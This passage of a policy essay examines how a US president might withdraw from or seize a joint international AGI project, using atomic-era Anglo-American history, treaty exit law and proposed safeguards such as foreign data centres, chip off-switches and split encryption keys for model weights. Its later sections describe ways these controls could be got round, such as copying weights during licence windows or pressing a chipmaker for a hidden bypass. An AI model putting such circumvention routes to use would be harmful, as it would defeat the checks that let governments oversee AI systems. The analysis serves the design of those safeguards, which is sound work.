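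Roosevelt made this agreement without a vote in Congress, and both governments kept it secret. In September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, he and Churchill went further and agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. Brown writes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about this second document. After he died in April 1945, responsible American officials had no authenticated text and had to ask Britain for one, although there was a copy among Roosevelt's own papers. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document that a trusted officer had flown out to him.

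The United States obtained British consent to use the bomb. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Field Marshal Wilson told the committee at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test, that his government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. The committee took note. Britain was also at war with Japan, so it had little reason to object. American officials followed the procedure, but the episode doesn't show that a British refusal would have stopped them.

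#### How the president and Congress ended the sharing

The executive branch began to restrict cooperation before Congress did. On 16 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then planned large reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson's later State Department history of the dispute, describes how American members of the Combined Policy Committee resisted because they worried that an enemy could easily reach reactors in Britain.

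They also argued that the UN Charter would require them to register a revised agreement, and that registering it could disrupt the UN's talks on controlling atomic weapons. Secrecy had let Roosevelt and Churchill move quickly, but it also gave their successors a reason not to renew the deal. By April 1946 the British were complaining that cooperation was neither full nor effective.

Prime Minister Clement Attlee appealed to Truman, arguing that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to the results. Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that Attlee had also urged the Canadian prime minister to take a strong position on what "full and effective cooperation" meant. Truman replied to Attlee that the phrase covered only basic science and did not oblige him to help build a plant. He said nobody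 had told him otherwise when he signed.

Truman had an arguable case under the Quebec Agreement, which was about winning the war and treated large plants separately. His position is much harder to reconcile with the promise at Hyde Park. His reading prevailed because no one outside the two governments could decide the question. A president in an AGI project could interpret a promise to share "relevant" research just as narrowly and never have to admit to a breach.

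Congress then made sharing much harder. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, put the American programme under civilian control. According to Brown, the original bill had offered some hope of scientific exchange with other countries, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the opponents of sharing. The final act made it a crime, punishable by death in some cases, to pass on "restricted data", which included both civilian and military information.

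Most members of Congress cannot have meant to break the Quebec Agreement, because Congress did not learn of it until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). Truman knew of it and signed the act anyway. If Roosevelt had sought Congress's approval in 1943, legislators might have written an exception for Britain, or at least would have known that they were breaking an agreement. But he could hardly have held an open debate about a secret weapon in wartime, and an AGI project that handled military secrets would have a similar problem.

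Official papers show that American officials were still working to remove the consent rule in late 1947, which suggests that it survived until 1948. The National Security Archive instead attributes the rule's end to the 1946 act, which did stop most sharing.

#### How Britain gave up its veto

Once leading senators knew about the consent rule, they wanted to get rid of it. In November 1947 Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett discussed it with Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the joint committee on atomic energy. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* lists "scrapping" the rule as the State Department's first aim. The department also wanted Britain to give up most of its stockpile of about 3,250 tons of uranium, because the American programme was running short. Vandenberg said he would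 have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett failed.

Britain badly needed that aid, which was to come through the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. Lovett did not want to trade aid for uranium openly, but he warned colleagues that Congress might do so if the talks failed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). He also acknowledged a feeling that the United States had already stalled the British more than once. In December he told the British and Canadians that he had brought the talks forward to keep the dispute out of Congress's debates on European aid. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) show him proposing to discard most of the wartime agreements and "start afresh". Whether or not he meant the remark about Congress as a threat, the British could see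 that Congress might demand uranium in return for aid if they refused.

The British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship any uranium, but they went home midway through the talks and came back ready to compromise. On 7 January 1948 the three governments recorded a new arrangement, called the Modus Vivendi, in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee. It made their earlier atomic agreements "null and of no effect", with some exceptions, mostly about uranium. Britain lost its veto, and the United States received all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years. In return Britain got an exchange of information in nine fields.

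In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett told Congress's atomic energy committee that the terms on information were "heavily loaded in our favor". His lawyers had advised that such an informal arrangement needed no Senate vote. Presidents gave Britain a veto and later removed it without a Senate vote either time, although in 1948 congressional leaders knew of the change and had pressed for it.

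The United States never broke the consent rule. It used the bomb in August 1945 with British agreement and did not use it again before Britain gave up its veto in 1948. But it restricted information, the part of the bargain Britain most needed, until Britain was willing to trade the veto for renewed access to some of it. Allies who held vetoes in an AGI project could face the same pressure, and a president who persuaded them to surrender their rights would not have broken the agreement.

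American distrust of British security later proved justified. Brown notes that the exposure in 1950 of Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had spied for the Soviet Union, ended any real prospect of a joint programme. Donald Maclean, who had helped keep the Combined Policy Committee's minutes for the British side, defected the next year. An ally that leaked model weights would likewise give a president a good reason, or a convenient excuse, to stop sharing.

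Attlee tried to recover some influence during the Korean War. In December 1950 Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, records that Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down did not make it better. The next day American officials drafted a weaker public statement that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed. They later had the promise to consult deleted from the version of the British minutes that the two governments exchanged, though the British kept it in their own files.

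Britain had more success where the United States needed British territory. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", according to the *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) in the Foreign Relations of the United States series. This commitment did not cover bombers flying from elsewhere. Brown finds no durable nuclear agreement between the two countries until 1958, after Britain had developed its own hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Sputnik satellites had alarmed the US government.

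### Doing less within NATO

A president can weaken a present-day alliance without breaking its rules. The North Atlantic Treaty does not require the United States to keep any particular number of troops in Europe, and if a member is attacked, each of the others need only take "such action as it deems necessary". According to The Week's *Trump probably can’t quit NATO but he can wreck it*, Trump could withdraw forces, cut off money for NATO operations, skip summits or leave the post of supreme commander in Europe vacant. Section 1250A does not explicitly forbid any of these.

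The Trump administration has already reduced its commitments to NATO. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. *Pentagon to Review U.S. Troop Levels in Europe, Reduce Crisis-Response Assets* (tuzarapost, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States was also cutting by about a third the fighter jets and some other assets it would make available to NATO in a crisis. NATO's secretary general confirmed that these cuts applied to forces the United States had pledged, not to troops already in Europe.

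Congress tried in 2025 to limit troop cuts. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) describes a law that bars the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe, giving up bases or removing major equipment without consulting allies and analysing the risks in detail. These limits are therefore conditional, and the administration could cite the current review as proof that it had met the conditions, since the review includes a risk assessment by the American commander in Europe and comments from allies.

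Allies once feared a cut of 25,000 troops, but by mid-November they expected about 5,000. A cut of that size from the roughly 80,000 that The Straits Times reports would leave 75,000, just below the law's floor. Fakti's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* (2026) cites a count of about 86,000 in March from a congressional analysis, which would leave 81,000. So whether the cut triggers the law's conditions depends on the starting date and on which temporary deployments the Pentagon included.

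Hegseth was due to give Trump his recommendations on 1 December. The Straits Times' *US to delay review of military presence in Europe* (2026) reported that two diplomats in Brussels said on 26 November that the announcement would probably be delayed until 2027. The Pentagon had not confirmed a delay or announced a decision, and Fakti reported that the results might still come later in December.

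Observers disagree about how much the floor would restrain Trump. Montenegro's defence minister says Congress has the final say on troop numbers. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, told IBTimes UK that she doubted the floor would survive a legal challenge, and pointed out that the administration had ignored Congress's instructions on funding before. An article in War on the Rocks reports that the administration has responded to parts of recent defence legislation by denying that Congress can limit its power or by refusing to comply.

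According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, the smaller cut has more to do with American interests than with the law. The Pentagon had realised how heavily its war against Iran relied on European bases, and it approved of the allies' higher defence spending. Democrats were also about to take control of Congress, and with it federal spending, which would make deep cuts harder for Trump to make.

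Congress could set a similar minimum for the computing power, staff and money that the United States contributes to an AGI project. The exception in the troop law would be a poor model, because the president's own officials write the risk assessment and decide when they have consulted enough. Congress could instead require its own vote before any cut below the minimum. It could also make the project publish what each member has delivered, so that allies and legislators would notice a shortfall before the president had built a separate programme with the resources he held back.

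## Exit terms written into the agreement

A president who wanted to leave an AGI agreement lawfully would have to follow its exit terms. Forethought's draft treaty has none, so governments that adopted it unchanged would fall back on the general law of treaties, most of which is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

### The default rules

Under Article 54 of the convention, a country can leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Article 56 sets a presumption against leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. If such a treaty implies a right to leave, the country must still give at least twelve months' notice.

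Lawyers disagree about which treaties imply a right to leave. According to Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, some regard leaving as an inherent right of states, while others consider peace treaties, border treaties and some international organisations permanent. Helfer also says that if a treaty has an end date but no withdrawal clause, Article 56 does not apply and no party may leave before that date. The allies could argue that Forethought's deadline for permanent arrangements is such an end date, while a president could reply that it is only a deadline for negotiations.

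The constitution of the World Health Organization has no withdrawal clause, so when Congress authorised US membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current financial year. The other members accepted this condition. The United States left in January 2026, a year after giving notice. If an AGI treaty did not mention withdrawal, Congress might well add a similar condition.

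Two other articles could give a president a reason to stop complying early. Article 60 covers serious breaches, and a president could use it as well as the allies. If one member's breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. Lawyers usually cite breaches of disarmament treaties as the example, but an ally's leak of the model weights might also qualify.

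Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary used this argument to justify abandoning a treaty on building dams on the Danube, but the International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997 and said that such claims should succeed only in exceptional cases. A president would have difficulty arguing that AGI was unforeseen if the treaty's purpose was to build it.

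Under Article 70, a country that leaves a treaty is freed from future duties but not from its existing debts or its responsibility for earlier violations. If the United States withheld a year's contribution and then withdrew, it would still owe the money, though the allies might be unable to collect it. Jain points out that the UN can take away the General Assembly vote of a member that is two years behind on its dues, but did not do so when the Reagan administration withheld money in the 1980s.

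The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never joined it, and accepts much of it only as customary law. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice said that the articles on breach and changed circumstances largely reflect custom. The status of Article 56 is less clear. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, political scientist Barbara Koremenos cites two scholars who consider its presumption against withdrawal to be custom, but Helfer reports that others dispute this. A president could therefore accept most of the convention and still deny owing the allies twelve months' notice. Allies who wanted to be sure of a notice period would have to put it in the treaty.

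### What governments usually accept

Governments usually write a way out into their agreements. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) examines a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and finds that 70% have withdrawal provisions. Only 13 have no withdrawal provision, no end date and no escape clause (a term that lets a member temporarily stop performing a duty). An AGI treaty with none of these terms would be very unusual.

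Governments also use these clauses. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and concludes that withdrawal is infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice. His figures do not separate defence treaties from others or show which countries withdraw most often, so they are a poor guide to what a president would do with AGI at stake.

According to Helfer, negotiators face a trade-off. If leaving is easy, more countries will join and they will promise more, because they can leave if the deal turns out badly. But members will invest less in the project, since their partners might leave. If leaving is hard, some countries will refuse to join, and those that do join may break the rules when complying becomes too burdensome. For a joint AGI project, very strict exit terms could lead a president who might otherwise have withdrawn openly to breach the agreement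 in secret.

The allies would have their own reasons to want an exit. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, argues that weaker states will usually join an organisation only if they have a veto or a right to leave. In the paper's model, a dominant group of members proposes policies that benefit itself at the expense of the rest. Suppose an ally gains 10 units from membership, and leaving without a legal right would do it 4 units of harm. The dominant group can then impose policies that do the ally up to 14 units of harm before it leaves, so the ally may end up worse off than if it had never joined. If the ally can leave freely, the limit is 10. If it has a veto, it can block the policies altogether.

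The evidence fits their argument but does not prove it. Of 264 international organisations founded since the Second World War, 146 had exit clauses. They appeared in 37 of the 48 organisations with weighted voting (77%) but only 39 of the 94 that required unanimity (41%). In Forethought's plan the United States could win most votes alone, so Daßler and colleagues would expect the allies to ask for an easy exit. If the United States had the same right to leave, a president could also withdraw whenever the allies' vetoes became inconvenient.

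The allies could ask for a treaty that made it easy for them to leave but hard for the United States. The American lease of Guantanamo Bay in Cuba has similarly unequal exit terms, which favor the United States. Under a 1934 treaty, the United States can end the lease by abandoning the base, but Cuba needs American consent to end it. The United States would probably resist being in Cuba's position, and the allies would need to offer a lot in return.

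### Restricting the right to leave

The simplest restriction is a fixed period during which nobody may withdraw. The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. A president who left an AGI project during the fixed period would be breaking international law. He also could no longer rely on the mainstream view of his domestic power to withdraw, which assumes that the withdrawal is lawful under international law. He could wait for the period to end or leave anyway. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's founding treaty gave them a right to leave. When they later returned, they accepted being treated as if they had only stopped participating for a time. But a president who had left to keep AGI for himself would have little reason to come back.

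The length of this period would be hard to choose. Five years might end just as AGI arrived, when the allies most needed protection, while twenty might be more than any government would accept. The treaty could instead tie the end of the period to an event. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, a country that gives notice of withdrawal during a war stays bound until there is peace and the release and return of protected people is complete. An AGI treaty could similarly prevent a withdrawal from taking effect during a training run, or until the members have secured the weights. However, the United States might worry that the allies would prolong a run to keep it in the treaty.

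A treaty could also require the other members to approve any withdrawal, perhaps by the same six-of-nine vote of founders that Forethought wants for major decisions. A president would then need five allies to agree before he could lawfully leave. If they refused, he could still send a notice and stop cooperating, and the allies could only argue that he was in breach. Guantanamo is a discouraging precedent here too. Cuba's government has wanted the base back since the revolution of 1959, but the consent rule holds because American forces occupy the land. If the computers were in Virginia, the allies would have no similar physical control to back a consent rule that favoured them. The rule would also be the hardest term to get through the Senate, because it would let foreign governments veto an American decision to leave.

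Most exit clauses let a country leave without giving a reason. Arms control treaties are the main exception. The INF Treaty's clause was typical, requiring six months' notice and a statement of reasons but letting the departing country judge whether those reasons were good enough. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book against building superintelligence, has a draft treaty restricting dangerous AI on its website, and Article XV of that draft uses nearly the same wording with twelve months' notice. Such a clause constrains a president very little. He must put an accusation or a fear in writing, which his critics can dispute, but he can use a pretext. Hardly any government would refuse to join because of such a clause.

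The treaty could require the president to give the evidence against an ally to the other members, or to an agreed panel, before the notice period began. That would make a false accusation riskier. American intelligence agencies would object if the evidence came from secret sources, and a president could cite their objections as a reason to ignore the rule.

### Making departure expensive

Under a forfeiture clause, a country that left would lose its shares in the project. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants founders to invest in proportion to their equity. A country with 52% of the equity would therefore invest $520 billion in one run of that size, and would forfeit its stake if it left.

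But the money would belong to American taxpayers, and a president who hoped to stay in power for life might not care much about losing it. And the shares would be valuable only if the project prospered without the United States. If he kept a copy of the best model and half the computers, the 52% he gave up might be worth little. Forfeiture would be a stronger deterrent to a president who wanted ordinary commercial success and had to explain the loss to Congress.

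Congress might refuse to pay for a stake that one president could forfeit. Existing institutions treat departing members more gently. The World Bank, for example, buys back their shares. Helfer also notes that few treaties outside trade carry a credible threat of financial penalties. Allies might get agreement to a smaller penalty, such as losing the profits of the last few years. The treaty should then cancel the departing country's votes, because otherwise the remaining members, with 48 of the 100 points, could not pass anything.

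#### Duties that continue after exit

A treaty can keep some duties in force after a member leaves. In an AGI project, these could include keeping the designs secret, not running the joint models without permission and not using them to train new ones. Withdrawing would then give a president no new legal freedom to use the models.

Investment treaties have long had terms of this kind, often called sunset or survival clauses. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that they commonly protect existing foreign investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. Drafters hoped the clauses would also discourage governments from leaving, but they may have had the opposite effect. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, studied 473 investment treaties between pairs of countries and found that countries receiving investment were more likely to withdraw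 unilaterally when the sunset period was longer. A long period may reassure investors, which lets a government leave without scaring them off. The finding is a correlation and concerns investment, but it suggests that continuing duties can protect the remaining members without preventing withdrawal.

Secrecy would be the easiest of these duties to agree on, because the United States would want it too. Without that duty, an ally could leave and share what its engineers had learned with a rival programme. A permanent limit on using the models would meet more resistance, especially from the American armed forces, which might depend on them by then.

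Checking compliance would be difficult. The draft treaty on the book's website would require a departing country to spend its notice period helping inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. For a joint AGI project, the inspectors would have to confirm that no copy of the weights remained in the United States. Because weights are easy to copy and hide, the inspectors could be confident of this only if they had controlled every copy from the beginning. A president who had left the agreement to use the models would also have a strong reason to expel the inspectors.

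#### Arbitration after exit

Helfer points out that a country that has properly left a treaty cannot be brought before the treaty's tribunal for not complying after it leaves. An arbitration clause in an AGI treaty would therefore have to outlast withdrawal and cover disputes about whether the withdrawal was valid and about the duties that continued after it. The treaty could also name an emergency arbitrator to decide within days whether a withdrawal notice was valid.

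A president could ignore the arbitrator, as earlier administrations ignored rulings on Nicaragua and on cars, but the ruling might still affect how others behave. Allied governments could agree in advance that a finding against the United States would automatically suspend its profits or its access to new models, so that no minister would be blamed for punishing Washington. The US government would dislike letting an outsider rule on a security dispute and see classified evidence. It might accept a clause covering only money, but that would leave out the allies' main concern.

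### Common property and the Euratom precedent

Forethought's draft makes the project the owner of the models. A president who took them would be taking property that no member had owned, and companies that used a stolen model might struggle to sell their products in allied countries. American AI companies would also have to let an international organisation own work based on their designs, which some would refuse.

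The 1957 treaty that founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, made it the owner of similarly sensitive material: the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear industries. The companies and governments that held the material had an unlimited right to use it and, subject to Euratom's inspections and controls, could in practice treat it much as their own.

The Euratom treaty had no exit clause. Euratom was one of only 11 organisations with weighted voting in the sample of Daßler and colleagues that lacked one. In 2009 the Lisbon Treaty extended the European Union's exit procedure to Euratom. A member must give notice and then has two years to negotiate terms, unless all members agree to extend the talks. Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave both the Union and Euratom.

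When the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, the withdrawal agreement transferred ownership of the Community's nuclear material in Britain to those who already had the right to use it. Britain also took over the Community's inspection equipment there and had to pay the Union for it. Britain remained responsible for its own spent fuel and radioactive waste.

Britain also had to replace the Community's inspections, because other countries might otherwise have stopped selling it nuclear fuel and equipment. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018, and the domestic nuclear regulator took over the work. The government signed new agreements with suppliers including the United States and Canada, and with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons.

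The process was orderly, but whoever already had the material ended up owning it. If an AGI project followed this precedent, the United States would keep the computers on its territory and perhaps pay the other members for their share. That might be a fair settlement for hardware, but it would be a poor one for allies who had joined to stop a president from controlling AGI alone.

Model weights are also harder to divide than uranium or plutonium, because a country can hand over a model and still keep a full copy. Allies could therefore receive everything they owned without taking anything away from the president. Limits on how he could use his copy would matter more than who owned it. He would also need the allies' goodwill less than Britain needed that of foreign nuclear suppliers.

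### Notice periods and the speed of AI

According to Helfer, the most common exit clause requires advance notice. Koremenos found that notice periods tend to be longer where each member is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Treaties more often bar withdrawal for an initial period where a government might later regret its own promise. A joint AGI project would have both problems. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains why long notice can attract members. Each member knows that it can eventually leave and that the others cannot leave suddenly.

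During the months of notice before a withdrawal takes effect, Congress can object, companies can sue and an election may take place. The president could claim a right to suspend the treaty in the meantime, as the Trump administration did with the INF Treaty. The United States might refuse a very long notice period because it would be unable to leave quickly if it discovered that an ally was passing secrets to China.

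A president can also use notice of withdrawal as a threat, since he can normally cancel it before it takes effect. Helfer describes how the United States used withdrawal in the 1970s and 1980s to press the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to change, and later rejoined both. In an AGI project, a president could give notice, demand more control and offer to cancel if the allies agreed. The treaty could discourage this by making notice irrevocable, or by suspending a country's votes once it gives notice.

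The usual notice periods are long relative to the pace of AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, is doubling roughly every four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave a similar figure of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At the four-month rate, task length would grow by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/4 over a notice period of *m* months. The table compares this with growth at half the speed.

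| Notice period | Example | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Taiwan's exit from Intelsat | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | INF Treaty | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | NATO; Vienna Convention default | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 24 months | Euratom, without an extension | 64 times | 8 times |

At the faster rate, if a model could do two weeks of a skilled person's work when the president gave notice, its successor a year later could do sixteen weeks' work. The 24-month figure is much less reliable than the others, because few technologies keep doubling so quickly for long. The underlying tests mostly involve software and similar tasks that a computer can score, and they count a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time or, in the institute's calculation, 80% of the time. METR, the research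 organisation that developed the measure, says its current tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. A president's power also does not increase in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do.

Models could improve a lot during a notice period, and this might favour the president. While the US remained a member, he would normally keep his access to new models, so a longer notice period could let him leave with a better one. The treaty could freeze a departing country's access on the day it gave notice, but a president who knew this would have a reason to copy the weights before giving notice.

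The allies could use a year's notice to recruit engineers, order chips and organise a project without the United States. But under Forethought's plan, half of the joint project's computers would still be on American soil when the year ended, and a president willing to break the treaty could have taken them over on the first day.

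## Computers, model weights and chips held by allies

A president who sent troops into the data centres in the United States could ignore the agreement's votes, courts and notice period. Allies would be in a stronger position if he also needed something his soldiers could not reach. They could keep some of the project's computers in their own countries, hold parts of the key that unlocks its models, or withhold equipment that American chip plants have to buy abroad.

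### Data centres in several countries

Forethought would place half of the computers outside the United States. These would be the hardest for a president to take, because seizing a data centre in Canada, unlike one in Virginia, would mean coercing or invading an ally. Governments could start on this part of the plan now, since it needs only ordinary buildings and chips.

The American half would still be very powerful. Forethought wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If the project's stock of computers grew in proportion, half of it would be 1.5 to 5 times what the largest run would have needed without the project. Training on half the chips would take roughly twice as long. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a president who had the weights could use them at once. He might also take over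 private companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, if the courts accepted such a broad reading of the Act.

Foreign data centres protect allies best before AGI exists, when a president who seized the project would have only an unfinished model and half the computers. The allies could also use these data centres to continue without him, provided they had the weights and enough engineers. If eight allied countries split their half equally, each would hold about 6% of the project's computers, too little to continue alone. Putting the whole allied half in one country would make it more useful in a crisis, but would give that country's government far more influence than the other allies.

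The project might also struggle to train one model across several countries, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, but leading models are much larger. If the project had to do each large training run at a single site, the allies would want that site outside the United States, and the US government would want it inside.

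### Shutdown switches

Forethought also wants every data centre to have kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries can use. *Taking control* (2023) had already suggested an emergency kill switch for MAGIC, a proposed multinational laboratory, but the laboratory itself would have operated it. Giving each government a switch is a stronger check on a president, since he would have to stop eight foreign leaders from using theirs.

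A switch that merely cut the power would not stop him for long, because soldiers at the site could restore it. A better design makes the chips stop unless someone keeps approving their use. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, and works as follows:

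1. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The random number changes each time, so an old licence cannot be reused. Disconnecting the data centre would not help a president either, because the chips would receive no new licences. But Petrie suggests licences should last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work. A president could use those days to copy the weights onto other chips, so allies would need a separate way to protect them.

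To unlock a chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of its security blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. His main concern is a secret private group with a budget of about $1 billion, and he considers a government with physical access to the chips harder to defend against. The US government would be harder still, because Nvidia is an American company and a president could press it to build in a hidden bypass. To guard against such sabotage, Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Allied inspectors would need the right and the skill to do both.

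Off-switches of this kind are still at the design stage. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and rated how close each was to use. The ones that matter most to a joint project are below.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 | What it could do for allies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now | Show whether the equipment matches what members have declared |
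| Checking a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term engineering | Reveal that chips have left a site, though not that troops have entered it |
| Secure areas on AI chips, strong enough for a treaty | Needs research and development | Hide the weights from the people operating the chips |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research and development | Stop the chips when approvals run out |
| Training runs that need several governments' digital signatures | Speculative, with no prototype | Prevent a run that too few members have approved |

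Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began at the start of 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A joint project could move faster because it would need them only in the chips it bought. But the president could then use ordinary chips elsewhere in the country, so the project would also need to know where those were. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips that securely report their location could eventually support international agreements.

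The United States might not agree to any of this, as MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding member would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This would prevent a president from capturing the allies' chips in working order, but the president would still have all the American ones. An ally would also be destroying its own investment, so it might wait for clearer evidence of a breach than it would before suspending a licence.

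*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar arrangement between rival blocs, in which each could disable much of the others' computing power by refusing to renew licences. The threat would be meant to let a country that was falling behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology, and nobody would expect regular shutdowns. In a joint project, allies could likewise demand inspections or access to a new model while work continued.

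### Splitting the key to the weights

Encrypted weights are useless without a key. Forethought wants the founders to hold parts of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. Shamir's method splits a secret into shares and requires at least a set number of them to recover it.

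Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of Britain, Japan and Canada should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Britain receives the point where *x* is 1 and *y* is 10, Japan receives (2, 13), and Canada receives (3, 16). If Japan and Canada combine their points, they can see that the line rises by 3 at each step and follow it back to *x* = 0, where *y* is the key, 7. Britain can't do this alone, because countless lines pass through its one point. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a prime number, so that a single share does not rule out any possible key.

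A rule of six out of nine needs a curve in place of a line:

*f*(*x*) = *S* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *S* is the key and the other five numbers are random. The nine founders each receive the curve's value at a different whole number *x* from 1 to 9. Any six of these values determine the curve and reveal *S*, while five leave every possible key equally likely. As with a major decision, the United States would need five allies to unlock the weights, and any four founders could block it by refusing.

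Six allies could also unlock the weights without the United States. The nine founders can form 84 groups of six, 28 of which contain only allies. Washington would probably reject a system that let foreign governments open the model against its wishes. The project could instead encrypt the weights twice, with one key for the United States and another split among the eight allies so that any five could recover it.

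| Who must combine to unlock the weights | Allies the US needs | Allies who can block the US | Can allies unlock without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any five of nine | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Any six of nine | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| The US and any five of eight allies | 5 | 4 | No |
| All nine | 8 | 1 | No |

The American share could be split so that the president would need the agreement of people he could not dismiss, such as the leaders of both parties in Congress. He could still try to take their shares by force, but even with the whole American share he would need the allies' shares, which would be in foreign capitals.

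When six holders combine their shares using Shamir's method, the complete key exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep the key and use it again. Newer methods let each holder do part of the decryption separately, so nobody assembles the key. *HE-OFT* (2026) uses one of these methods to let several parties adapt an AI model without revealing their data to one another. The method works with any threshold from two participants up to all of them, but the tested version requires all of them. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), which applies Shamir's method to data from industrial plants, also requires every plant's share.

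The mathematics of split keys is well established, but no government has publicly used it to control a leading AI model. AI companies use simpler controls. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to authorise access to its model weights and limits how fast data can leave the computers that store them. These rules protect the company against thieves and disloyal staff, but they would not protect allies against a president who controlled the organisation that made the rules.

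### Weights in use

A split key protects the weights in storage, but a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model. If the six founders decrypted them for use in an American data centre, the staff there might be able to copy them, and the president would then no longer need the allies' permission to run the model. New weights might also be copied during training, because they first appear on the training chips, before anyone has encrypted them.

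One remedy is to encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that hold their own secret keys inside protected hardware. If those chips also needed regular licences, a president who seized the building could not keep them running after the licences expired, and the weights would not run anywhere else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could support both the encryption and the licences, with a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor to check how each chip is used. But it lists several unsolved technical problems and says early versions may have to compromise on security.

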